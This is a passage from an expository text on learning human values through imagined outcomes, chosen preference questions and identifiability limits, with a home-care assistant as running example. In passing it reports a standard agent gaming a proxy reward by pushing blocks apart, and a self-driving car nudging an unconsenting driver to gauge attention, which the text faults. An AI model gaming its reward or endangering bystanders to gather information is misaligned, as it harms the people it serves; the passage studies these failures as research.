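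People can judge imagined outcomes instead of real ones only if the imagined outcome resembles what would really happen and people react to it much as they would to the real event. Engineers have worked mostly on making imagined outcomes realistic, while economists and psychologists have studied how people react to them.

### How ReQueST composes its questions

Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") for an agent that knows neither how its world works nor what its user wants. The agent proceeds as follows:

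1. It learns a simulator from records of earlier behaviour. Given a situation and an action, the simulator predicts what will happen next.
2. It uses the simulator to compose short clips of behaviour that should be informative.
3. The user labels each step of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The agent retrains several neural networks (four in the experiments) to predict the labels. The networks learn from the same labels but start from different random settings, so they can disagree about situations that no label covers.
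5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with what the networks predict. Then it acts in the real world, using the simulator to look for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

Each label stands for a fixed reward. In one experiment, the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so a step with a 90% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe had a predicted reward of −1.

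Ideally, the agent would choose the clips with the highest value of information. But it would then have to work out how each possible answer would change everything it does later, in surroundings it may not have seen yet. ReQueST instead makes four kinds of clip, each with a simpler aim. In a car-racing game, they looked like this:

| Aim of the clip | What the car does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement among the networks | drives to the edge of the road and slows down | settle what the labels have left open |
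| High predicted reward | follows the road and takes a bend | expose bad behaviour that the networks rate highly |
| Low predicted reward | leaves the road as fast as it can | add examples of danger, which ordinary driving rarely provides |
| Novelty | stands still | cover situations unlike those already labelled |

The measure of disagreement is the average distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between each network's prediction and the mean prediction. This equals the information gain from a label if the networks are treated as equally probable rival models. A label gives one bit of information when two networks are certain that a step is unsafe and the other two are certain that it is neutral, and none when all four consider the two labels equally likely.

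Clips with a high predicted reward let the user catch a mistake before the agent acts on it. In a navigation task, the networks were trained on demonstrations that ended in a goal region, and they predicted even higher rewards further in the same direction. ReQueST therefore generated clips of points well beyond the goal. The user labelled these neutral, and later clips with a high predicted reward clustered inside the goal.

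### Realistic or informative?

An agent that may invent anything can invent scenes that make no sense. ReQueST therefore looks for the clip with the highest value of

usefulness of the clip for its aim + λ × log(probability of the clip according to the simulator)

When λ is zero, the agent can show outcomes that the simulator rates as infeasible. In home care, it might show a client an implausible scene in which forty relatives meet to discuss the client's bathroom records. The client's reaction would tell us little about how they would feel about a weekly report to one daughter. When λ is very high, the agent shows only outcomes that the simulator rates as feasible, which may leave out the rare cases that would distinguish between the models.

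No single value of λ worked best in all the experiments. In the car-racing game, people would find invented scenes hard to interpret, and strictly feasible clips worked best. In the navigation task, the agent could learn about the danger only if it was free to ask about places it could not reach in one step, so a λ of zero worked best. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits.

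### Results with simulated users

Computer programs that knew the true rewards simulated the user in all these experiments. The navigation task used a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started far from the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, with the trap between it and the goal. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baseline methods could use feedback only on places the agent had actually visited. They didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

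The design of this experiment favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues wrote the simulator by hand instead of having the agent learn it, and each question could be about any point on the map. When the agent started from the same corner in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Questions about imagined outcomes are therefore most useful for dangers that ordinary experience doesn't reveal.

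The car-racing game is a better test of the whole procedure, because the agent learned its simulator from images and faced the same conditions in training and in the test. ReQueST still beat both baselines, mainly because the baselines rarely left the road and learned little about what lay beyond it. It also did better than a method that chose clips from the same simulator at random. ReQueST's performance fell most when the clips with low predicted reward were left out.

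To get data for the racing simulator, Reddy and colleagues had the car act at random. This does no harm in a game, but a home-care assistant that learned about the world by handing out pills at random would cause the harm that the clips are supposed to prevent. The researchers reply that one simulator can serve many later tasks, so the agent would do the harm only once. They also suggest replacing the random actions with recordings of careful experts or of past accidents.

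### Human raters and blurry apples

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues replaced both the random behaviour and the simulated users with people. Their agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of a three-dimensional arena. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each carefully exploring the arena, which produced 15,000 recordings for the simulator. Contractors then spent ten hours judging 700 simulated clips, drawing a curve for each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment.

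The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena. The contractors caused all the remaining unsafe events while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues discarded every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole procedure, the agent was about as safe as before, even though neither it nor its simulator had encountered a fall in training.

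In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined a standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agents could do the task, because the contractors had marked any approach to the blocks as bad.

The contractors followed written instructions, such as to draw the lowest value whenever the agent came close to the edge and to draw higher values as it approached an apple. The experiment therefore shows that people can communicate a rule by judging simulated clips, but not that their judgments would reveal what they care about when nobody has given them a rule.

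The simulator wasn't good enough to certify an agent as safe, either. Apples appeared and disappeared, long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours, and contractors had to enter a zero when they couldn't tell what was happening. Rahtz and colleagues also chose some settings based on how well the agents did in the actual arena, which they acknowledge nobody could do in a real task where failures cause harm.

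They also worry about harm that comes without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor does no damage until it lets go, so recordings of careful behaviour contain no near misses for a simulator to learn from. Recordings of plastic cups might help, if the simulator generalises from plastic to porcelain.

### Faster questions and better films

Later researchers changed the kind of judgement that people give. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) had users compare pairs of behaviours from a learned simulator. Their robots needed far less interaction with the real environment than robots without a simulator. *UBP2* (2026) describes an agent that combines two of ReQueST's aims in one score, the predicted reward plus the agent's uncertainty. In most tasks, it succeeded earlier than agents whose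 scores left out uncertainty.

ReQueST is also slow to use. When Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran it on the car-racing game with a real user in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute. For one of the best models, the user would have waited four hours for 75 clips. In their own method, DROPJ, the user drives the simulated car for about five minutes in total, sometimes going off the road on purpose. The program then draws pairs of clips from these drives, and the user says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.

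The program treats a choice based on safety as completely firm and a preference as 75% firm. After 500 pairs, which took the user about 66 minutes, the car almost never touched the grass, though it covered less road than a car whose user had given only preferences. There is weaker evidence that clips from a human driver also lead to better driving than ReQueST's clips (p = 0.06, one-sided test).

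A crude simulator was often enough for this simple objective. When the simulator was trained on 25 recorded games instead of 600, it could barely render a bend, but the car still drove fairly well. The car did much worse when the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass. They think the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green, much like the program that learned to identify tank pictures by their brightness.

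Kazantzidis and colleagues then gave 600 pairs to a second person and compared the answers. Both people skipped 172 of the pairs, in part because the simulator had produced something impossible or the case was debatable. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that involved danger and 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe. This is discouraging for home care, because Comfort, Independence and Privacy differ mainly over which of two safe days is better. The assistant also couldn't check the client's answer against a second person's, since only the client knows which day is better.

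Wrong answers about dangerous pairs did more damage than wrong answers about safe ones. When the researchers changed 60% of the answers about safe pairs at random, the car drove only a little worse. When they corrupted the answers about dangerous pairs, the car tolerated an error rate of up to about 10% but failed above 15%. A method that relies on imagined danger therefore needs people to judge that danger reliably.

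All these clips were small and blurry, but newer video generators produce far more convincing scenes. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace and had a video model predict what the robot would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props and saw the same kinds of unsafe behaviour. They were looking for faults in the robot, but a client could watch such videos too.

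Some systems use software to judge imagined outcomes. In *WAtcher* (2026), a robot predicts the visual result of each short stretch of movement, and a separate module makes it back off if the result looks dangerous. On the tasks used in training, this cut the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering the success rate. The module learned from about 25,000 examples that a program had labelled using physical events, such as collisions and objects losing their support. No sensor records whether a client feels watched, so in home care a person would still have to judge the imagined outcomes.

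Better pictures can also make a mistaken prediction more persuasive. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, separates how good an imagined outcome is from whether to trust the simulation. Skipping the second check causes problems for robots, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) examines safety filters that let violations through because their simulator is wrong. If the film shows the daughter ringing once, but she would really ring every evening, the client may sincerely approve of an outcome that won't happen.

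### When nothing is at stake

Even if a film shows an outcome perfectly, the client gives up nothing by choosing it. Economists have studied this problem for decades, because they often ask people what they would pay for something that isn't for sale, such as a cleaner lake. Where they can compare the answers with actual payments, the answers are usually higher. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias.

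Estimates of hypothetical bias vary. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combines 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviews 159 comparisons from 50 papers and finds that stated amounts were on average 3.2 times the actual ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* finds an average bias of only 21% for such goods. Part of the variation may be statistical, since extreme values are common in this literature and some researchers have removed them.

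How much people overstate a value seems to depend on what the question is about, so an agent can't always trust their rankings, as it could if they overstated everything by the same factor. Suppose the client says that privacy is worth 40 pounds a month to them and extra help is worth 30. If they overstate privacy by a factor of two and help by 21%, the real figures are 20 and about 25, and the assistant ranks the two in the wrong order.

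Schmidt and Bijmolt also found, against conventional wisdom, that indirect methods, which infer a price from other answers, overstate it more than asking for the price directly. Reward learning also infers amounts from other judgements, so it may share this bias. Nobody in these studies was labelling clips, however, so the size of the bias may not carry over. A user who says that a car has left the road isn't promising anything, so the bias is more likely to matter when labelling a clip means saying what the client would give up, such as an hour of help in exchange for a day without sensors.

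In moral dilemmas, people can be more willing to harm one to spare several when the choice seems real than when they imagine it. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told participants that five mice in a cage were about to get a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse in another cage instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know this. About one in six let the five mice be shocked, while about one in three of the people who only read about the situation said they would. The participants' answers to a set of written dilemmas also did not predict who would press the button.

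A user's labels for simulated trolley cases might therefore be more deontological than their actions would be. The labels aren't necessarily wrong, because someone with seconds to decide in front of live animals may act in a way they later regret, and the calmer answer may be closer to what they value. The experiment does show that an agent needs separate choice models for imagined and real cases.

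### What reduces the gap

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the bias before they answer, a method economists call cheap talk. Cummings and Taylor (1999), in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*, read participants a long explanation of the bias, and votes on imaginary donations then came close to votes on real ones. However, when List (2001), in *Do Explicit Warnings Eliminate the Hypothetical Bias in Elicitation Procedures?*, tried a warning in sports card auctions, it worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers.

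Another remedy is to ask people how sure they are of their answers. In *Using Donation Mechanisms to Value Nonuse Benefits from Public Goods*, Champ and colleagues (1997) found that stated donations matched actual ones fairly well when they counted only people who were completely certain. The assistant could easily add this question to each film. But it would have to choose the cut-off carefully, because a strict one would also discard answers from honest clients who are rarely certain of anything.

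An agent can also give some of the answers real consequences. Golovin and colleagues paid people for one of their 30 choices in their lottery experiment. The assistant could show the client ten possible versions of next Tuesday and then carry out one of the client's choices at random. All ten versions would have to be safe to carry out, so this doesn't work for the films about sharing the records.

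For outcomes too harmful to try, the assistant could estimate the client's bias from harmless cases. It could show the client a film of a late lunch, serve lunch late the next day and compare the two reactions. After enough comparisons, it would know roughly how much to discount the client's reactions to films. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias for more valuable products. If the bias also grows with the severity of a harm, a correction based on late lunches will be too small for the outcomes that are too harmful to try.

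## How well do chosen questions work for robots and language models?

In most experiments with chosen questions, a person compares two behaviours, usually in a simulation, and says which is better. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the robot needs many answers. The number can depend heavily on which pairs it shows the person.

### The standard loop

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person cares about four features: how close the cup comes to a laptop, how close it comes to the person, how high it is above the table and how upright it stays. A value model here is a list of weights, one for each feature, and it scores a path by the formula

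reward = sum over the features of (weight × total amount of the feature along the path)

The robot repeats four steps:

1. It draws a sample of weight lists from its current beliefs, because it can't consider every possible list.
2. For many candidate pairs of paths, it calculates how probable each answer would be under every list in the sample, using the Boltzmann formula.
3. It shows the person the pair with the highest information gain.
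4. It updates its beliefs with the answer and starts again.

Suppose the sample contains only two lists, one with most of the weight on the laptop and one with most of it on the person. A question that pairs a path near the laptop with one near the person separates the lists well. If the lists give the first path probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of being chosen, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information. If both paths stay clear of everything, both lists give probabilities near 0.5 and the answer provides almost no information.

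### Questions that people can answer

An early version of the loop scored pairs differently. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh and colleagues had the robot pick the question that would remove the most "volume" from its set of possible weights. When the robot applies Bayes' rule to an answer, its probabilities add up to less than one until it rescales them, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. The answer isn't known in advance, so the robot scores each question by the answer that would remove less.

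In the home-care example, the question about two days gets a "yes" with an overall probability of 0.56. A "yes" therefore removes 0.44 and a "no" removes 0.56, so the question scores 0.44. Now suppose the assistant describes the same day twice and asks which the client prefers. Every model predicts a coin toss, and either answer removes half the volume:

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
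|---|---|---|
| Two different days | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| The same day twice | 0.50 | 0 |

The useless question gets the highest volume score possible for a yes-or-no question, 0.50, so it ranks first. When the Boltzmann formula is the choice model, volume removal ranks yes-or-no questions exactly as uncertainty sampling does, so it also favors questions on which everyone is undecided.

In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume with information gain. A question provides no information gain if its answer would be completely unpredictable even if the robot knew the person's values, so the robot favours pairs on which each candidate model makes a confident prediction and the models disagree. Someone with definite values can answer such a question easily. In simulations and a user study, they found that people got easier questions and the robot learned faster. Their method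 also stops when no remaining question is informative enough to justify the burden of asking it.

The robot calculates how easy a question is only from the difference in reward between the options. It would count a pair of twenty-minute films with very different endings as easy, although watching them would exhaust the client.

### Asking about what the person forgot to teach

Often a person first guides the arm a few times, and the robot infers some weights from these demonstrations before it asks anything. But someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and away from the laptop may pay little attention to how close it comes to their own face. The robot may then conclude with some confidence that closeness to people doesn't matter, and it has to use its first questions to correct that error.

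Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to detect which features the demonstrations neglected, and they edit the robot's beliefs before the first question. For features that the person taught well, the robot keeps what it learned. For neglected features, it discards its estimate and starts with no assumption about the weight. For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain produces pairs that differ in those features without further instruction.

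In simulation, this improved the reward of the paths the robot rated highest by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of tasks and neglected features. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

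The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who answered ten questions in each of two tasks under each of four conditions. The edited beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also reduced the reported workload. However, the researchers told participants what the robot should aim for and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore shows that the method helps people communicate goals they already know, under better conditions than a real robot would have.

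In the simulations, robots that used explanations improved quickly and then got worse when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. The simulated person answered as if only the named feature existed, so the answers gave no information about how to trade that feature off against the others. Similarly, a home-care client who follows an instruction to think only about the sensors won't reveal how much help they would give up to have them off.

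All these questions used simulated movements because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe. Merker and colleagues note that a safety filter doesn't fully solve this problem, because the person then sees only acceptable behaviour. Earlier work found that reward models trained on such data overrate behaviour that people would reject.

### Choosing between reward functions

The options in a question can also be whole reward functions. Designers often write a reward function, watch how the robot behaves, and rewrite the function until the behaviour looks right. This ensures good behaviour only in the environment where they watched the robot. A designer who trains a robot on grass and paths may not think to include lava in the reward function, and the robot may later walk into it.

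Inverse reward design (2017) treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the goal. The designer probably chose that function because it led to good behaviour in training, so it is weak evidence about anything absent from training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann and colleagues, 2018) turned this method into a series of questions. The robot uses information gain to choose a small set of reward functions, then asks the designer which would work best in the training environment.

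The designer's choice is again modelled with the Boltzmann formula, applied to the behaviour that each reward function would produce. Even if all the functions are poor, the choice between them shows which mistakes the designer considers worse, information that a perfect demonstration would not reveal. Mindermann and colleagues report that their method did substantially better in test environments than the version with a single reward function, and that it could infer a complicated true reward from questions about simple reward functions.

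The designer has to know what each function would make the robot do, so this kind of question suits engineers with a simulator. A home-care client would find it much easier to compare descriptions of two days.

### A car that tests another driver

In the examples so far, the person knew that the robot was asking something. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh and colleagues had a self-driving car test whether another driver was attentive or distracted. It modeled each kind of driver with a reward function that predicted how such a driver would respond to the car.

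Attentive and distracted drivers behave much alike when travelling steadily in a neighbouring lane, so a self-driving car gets little information by watching them. The car therefore planned its movements using a score that added information gain to its ordinary driving reward. On a highway, it moved slightly towards the other driver's lane or braked a little in front of them. At an intersection, it edged forward. An attentive driver should react to these movements, while a distracted one is more likely to carry on.

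To test this, the researchers had people drive in a simulator, sometimes with their full attention on the road and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The car that probed identified the driver's state significantly better than a car that only watched.

The same trial on a real road would be riskier, and the risk would depend on what the car was testing for. Suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.2 that the driver is distracted. An attentive driver gives way to its nudge with a probability of 0.9, and a distracted one with a probability of 0.2. The information gain is 0.28 bits. If the driver doesn't give way, the probability of distraction rises to 0.67 and the car should move back at once, but this is also when the nudge is most likely to cause a collision. With a gentler nudge, an attentive driver might give way with a probability of 0.5, and a distracted one with a probability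 of 0.1. That would be safer, but the information gain would fall to 0.09 bits.

Adding a term for information gain to the driving reward does not firmly limit this danger, so a cap on expected or worst-case harm would suit this case better. Unlike a home-care client, the other driver has no say in the test and little to gain from it.

### When every question takes a trial

People can't compare two settings on a device such as a walking exoskeleton without trying them, and the device can't initially predict how a setting will affect a particular person. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) have the device learn two models together. One predicts the outcome of each setting, such as how much energy the person uses, and the other infers how the person values those outcomes. The person compares each new setting with the previous one, so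 every comparison takes only one new trial.

Information gain alone can pick a comparison that would be very informative but that the device can't reliably produce. Park and Collins therefore look one step ahead with a method called boundary lookahead:

1. The device collects settings for which it can't yet predict whether the person would prefer them to the current one.
2. For each setting it might try, it predicts the possible outcomes and answers, and works out how both models would change.
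3. It picks the setting that is expected to remove the most uncertainty across the whole collection, so a trial can earn credit for teaching the device about bodies, values or both.

They measured how many comparisons each method needed before it wrongly predicted only 10% of a simulated user's preferences. The times assume two minutes for each trial:

| How the device chooses | Comparisons needed | Time |
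|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Few people would spend nearly fourteen hours testing an exoskeleton, but the test deliberately included many pairs of settings that were almost equally good. When Park and Collins left out pairs with small differences, boundary lookahead needed only about 50 comparisons, or 100 minutes. The number of questions therefore depends heavily on how fine a distinction the device has to make, and a device that only has to avoid clearly worse settings can stop asking early.

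The figures come from 30 simulated users. The researchers also tried simulated users whose responses followed other mathematical patterns, and after 1,000 comparisons the error was about 6% to 8% for all of them. They have not yet tested the method on people, who get tired and whose sense of comfort may change over a long session.

The coffee-carrying robot had eight features to consider, including irrelevant ones, and the simulated exoskeleton users had eight outcomes, yet the robot made good progress in ten questions. It started with demonstrations and used a model in which each feature has a fixed weight, while the exoskeleton had to learn a reward function that could take almost any smooth shape. The studies also measured different things, and a robot can find a good path without predicting every comparison correctly.

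### Richer answers in radiotherapy

Another way to need fewer questions is to learn more from each answer. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for brachytherapy, a treatment in which doctors place a radiation source inside the body close to the tumour. A plan must give the tumour a high dose while sparing the organs around it. The doctor states soft bounds, which are targets, and hard bounds, which the plan must not violate. For example, the doctor may aim to cover over 95% of the tumour but require at least 90%, and may aim to keep the bladder's dose below 513 centigrays but rule out any plan above 601.

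The program shows a few plans that fit these bounds, and the doctor responds by moving one bound. The program treats this move as a ranking of the plans just shown, with those closest to the new bound at the top. It treats each stated bound as a noisy measurement of what the doctor wants. It also checks whether relaxing a bound slightly would reveal a much better plan.

In a case study, one expert used the program on three past patients' cases, with 30 minutes for planning. Chen and colleagues scored each plan against the one that clinicians had approved. A score of 1 means the two were equally good on average over six objectives. The new method scored 1.11. Methods based on comparisons or rankings scored between 0.80 and 0.82, although they chose their questions by information gain. In one case, the expert used the new method to find a plan with more tumour coverage and a lower bladder dose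 than the approved plan.

This is encouraging, but the result comes from one expert and three cases, and an average over six objectives can hide a worse result for one organ. In a separate study, 21 people who used the methods to choose magazine covers rated setting bounds as more mentally demanding (3.75 out of 5) than the simpler methods (2.25 to 3.00), but they also found bounds more expressive.

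A hard bound could be particularly useful to the home-care assistant. If the client says that no record from the bathroom may ever leave the house, the assistant learns a rule that dozens of comparisons between ordinary days might not reveal.

### From weights to language models

Calculating information gain requires a sample of rival reward functions. The sample is easy to draw when each function is a short list of weights, but much harder when each is a neural network with thousands or billions of parameters. Researchers often train several networks separately and treat them as rivals. ReQueST, for example, uses four. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead let one network vary along only 200 directions and track the uncertainty in those. They can then draw as many rival networks as they like, and training takes about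 a fifth as long as with separate networks. They don't know whether this will work for reward models as large as today's language models.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) avoids the difficulty by leaving the language model unchanged. The language model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the reward model learns only how to weight them. The aim is to predict which response people prefer in every pair in a collection, using as few human labels as possible.

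One method keeps a confidence interval for the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair. Suppose the interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5 for one pair and from −0.1 to 0.3 for another. The first interval is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so it is already clear which response is better. The method therefore selects the second pair for the next question, because its winner is still in doubt. Standard designs that use only the width would select the first.

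Zhao and Jun calculate the savings for a simple case. There are d pairs, and a label for one pair reveals nothing about the others. In all but one, the difference in reward is 1, and in the last it is a small number ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of labels needed are:

- d/ε² if the method always asks about the widest interval
- d + 1/ε² if it asks about the pair with the most remaining doubt

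With 15 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these come to 1,500 and 115. The older method keeps asking about all 15 pairs until it has settled the hardest one. Zhao and Jun prove a limit on the number of labels for a more elaborate algorithm, which depends on how difficult the particular collection is. They also prove that no method can improve much on the main part of that limit, as long as no preference is too one-sided.

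In tests on Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses, the simpler method predicted preferences more accurately than five other methods, including random choice. It also picked better responses out of eight candidates, according to two other reward models, though some of the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero.

Trying to settle every pair burdens the people who answer, however, because the hardest pairs are near-ties. Bıyık's version of the loop tries to avoid these because people find them difficult. A mistake about a near-tie also does the least harm, since both options are almost equally good. The burden did not matter in the test with Anthropic's data, where people had already given all the labels. But a home-care assistant that followed the same rule might tire its client with questions about whether to serve lunch at 12:00 or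 12:15.

### Asking in conversation

A language model can make up its own questions for a user. *BED-LLM*, a 2025 paper by Choudhury and colleagues, describes a way to choose among them. The model proposes several accounts of what the user wants and several questions, predicts the answer to each question under each account, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. It then discards the accounts that don't fit the user's answer. In games of twenty questions and in a task of inferring a user's preferences, this method did substantially better than telling the model to ask good questions.

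Such questions could resolve the ambiguity in the Deep Value Benchmark, where the models had to guess whether a user cared about a value or a surface feature. Suppose a model could ask the user, and started with a probability of 0.3 for the value and 0.7 for the surface feature. If 90% of users' answers reflect what they care about, another example with the usual pairing would give no information, while a choice between the value and the feature would give 0.46 bits on average. One answer in favour of the value would raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.79.

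The benefit depends on the model proposing both explanations. If all its explanations are about formal wording, it will have no reason to ask about harm.

### When to stop asking and start acting

An assistant in daily use has to act between questions, and each question has a cost. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies this in a toy problem. An agent chooses among actions with uncertain outcomes, and a person has preferences about those outcomes. The agent sees each outcome but never the reward, which is how much the person likes that outcome. It can ask about the person's preferences at a cost of 1 per question.

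Several familiar strategies do badly. An agent that asks all its questions first and then acts on the answers may settle on the wrong action, in which case it loses a little on every step forever. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to how companies collect preferences to train a language model and then release it without further exploration. Asking on a fixed schedule also does badly. An agent that asks at least once every 100 steps loses at least 10,000 over a million steps, however much it already knows.

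Thompson sampling, a popular method for balancing learning against collecting reward, fails for a different reason. The agent draws one complete hypothesis from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best if it were true. Asking gives a reward of −1 and every other action gives at least 0, so asking is not the best action under any hypothesis, and the agent never asks.

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, compares what the agent loses at each step with what it learns. The agent chooses the mixture of actions with the lowest value of

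(expected shortfall from the best action)² ÷ expected information about which action is best

Suppose the best action would earn 0.7 and the agent's current favourite earns 0.5 on average, a shortfall of 0.2. Assume also that acting on the favourite teaches the agent nothing. Asking a question provides 0.5 bits but has a shortfall of 1.7, because it earns nothing and carries a penalty of 1. If the agent always asks, the ratio of squared shortfall to information is 5.8. The ratio is lowest, at 2.4, when the agent asks on about 13% of steps. Once the agent has learned enough to reduce the favourite's shortfall to 0.02, the best share of steps for asking falls to about 1%. The agent therefore asks less often as it learns, without following a schedule or ever stopping permanently.

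Jeon and Van Roy prove that such an agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. They didn't test the rule on a language model, and they assume the person's preferences never change. A client's wishes may change after an illness or a bereavement, so an occasional scheduled question could be well worth asking.

### When random questions do as well

Choosing questions helps only if the agent estimates its own uncertainty well. Zhou and Biyik compared random questions with chosen ones on 12 simulated tasks, such as running and steering through a maze. They tested five ways of representing a network's uncertainty and allowed 60 questions per task. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five. The common rule of picking the pairs on which the sampled networks disagreed most did worse than random choice with at least one.

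Even information gain did worse than random choice in some of Park and Collins's tests. It was worse at predicting preferences between very different settings, which should be the easy ones. It also needed more comparisons than random choice with the highest number of outcomes they tried. They think that with so many outcomes, the rival reward functions disagree most about unusual settings with hardly any data, and information gain keeps selecting those. Random questions cover the whole range. In the lottery experiments of Golovin and colleagues, three deliberate methods also did worse than random choice.

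Better predictions may not lead to better behaviour, either. Zhou and Biyik trained simulated robots on the reward models that the five methods had learned with chosen questions, and the robots performed about equally well whichever method was used.

The time needed to choose a question also matters. In Park and Collins's main test, one question chosen by boundary lookahead replaced about 2.3 random ones. If each answer takes two minutes, choosing questions this way no longer saves time once the person has to wait more than about 2.6 minutes for each one. ReQueST took over three minutes to compute each clip in the car-racing game, which would exceed that limit.

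Choosing questions at random is a reasonable default when they are quick and harmless and the agent's uncertainty estimates are poor, but it is unsuitable when some of the tests can do damage. If the home-care assistant picked one of its three tests at random, it would send the sensor data to the client's family one time in three.

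## Which value models can no test separate?

An agent can't separate two models that predict the same response to every question it can ask. Suppose the home-care client walks to the shop every day by the river path, which takes 30 minutes, instead of the main road, which takes 20. The client may enjoy the view, or may want to arrive quickly but plan badly, for example by misjudging how far the path bends. Both explanations predict the river path every day, so observing more walks would not change their probabilities.

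A value model is identifiable if enough data of the permitted kind would single it out. Daily walks can't show whether the client likes the view or plans badly, so the assistant might look for other data. It could tell the client that the road is ten minutes quicker. If the client still takes the river path, they probably like the view, but this evidence rules out only some kinds of bad planning. The client may also be someone who plans badly and ignores advice.

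### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the extreme case of this problem, in which an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They ask which pairs of a planner and a reward function would produce exactly that behaviour. The planner is whatever turns the person's values into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

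Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because one can always imagine a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour anyway. All of these pairs fit the client's walks:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| plans well | values the view |
| plans as badly as possible | hates the view |
| takes the river path whatever the values are | values nothing |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the client in fact does, 0 for anything else |
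| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the client in fact does, 0 for anything else |

An assistant that acted on the second row would keep the client away from the river. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem to show how much is at stake. Whatever an agent does, some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

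Scientists with several explanations for the same data often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They argue that this doesn't help:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour. A program for any pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour.
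2. Another short addition turns a program for the behaviour into one of the last three pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs. The client who hates the view and plans terribly is about as simple as the one who likes it and plans well.
4. The right pair is probably more complex than the last three, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the right pair would have to include the size of each effect.

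The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that changing the order of questions can change a person's account of their own values. The argument doesn't depend much on this step, because if it is false, the right pair still only ties with the others. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that penalising slow programs as well as long ones makes little difference.

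### What psychology and other evidence can add

People judge each other's values all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Under their result, an agent can still learn values if someone supplies such assumptions.

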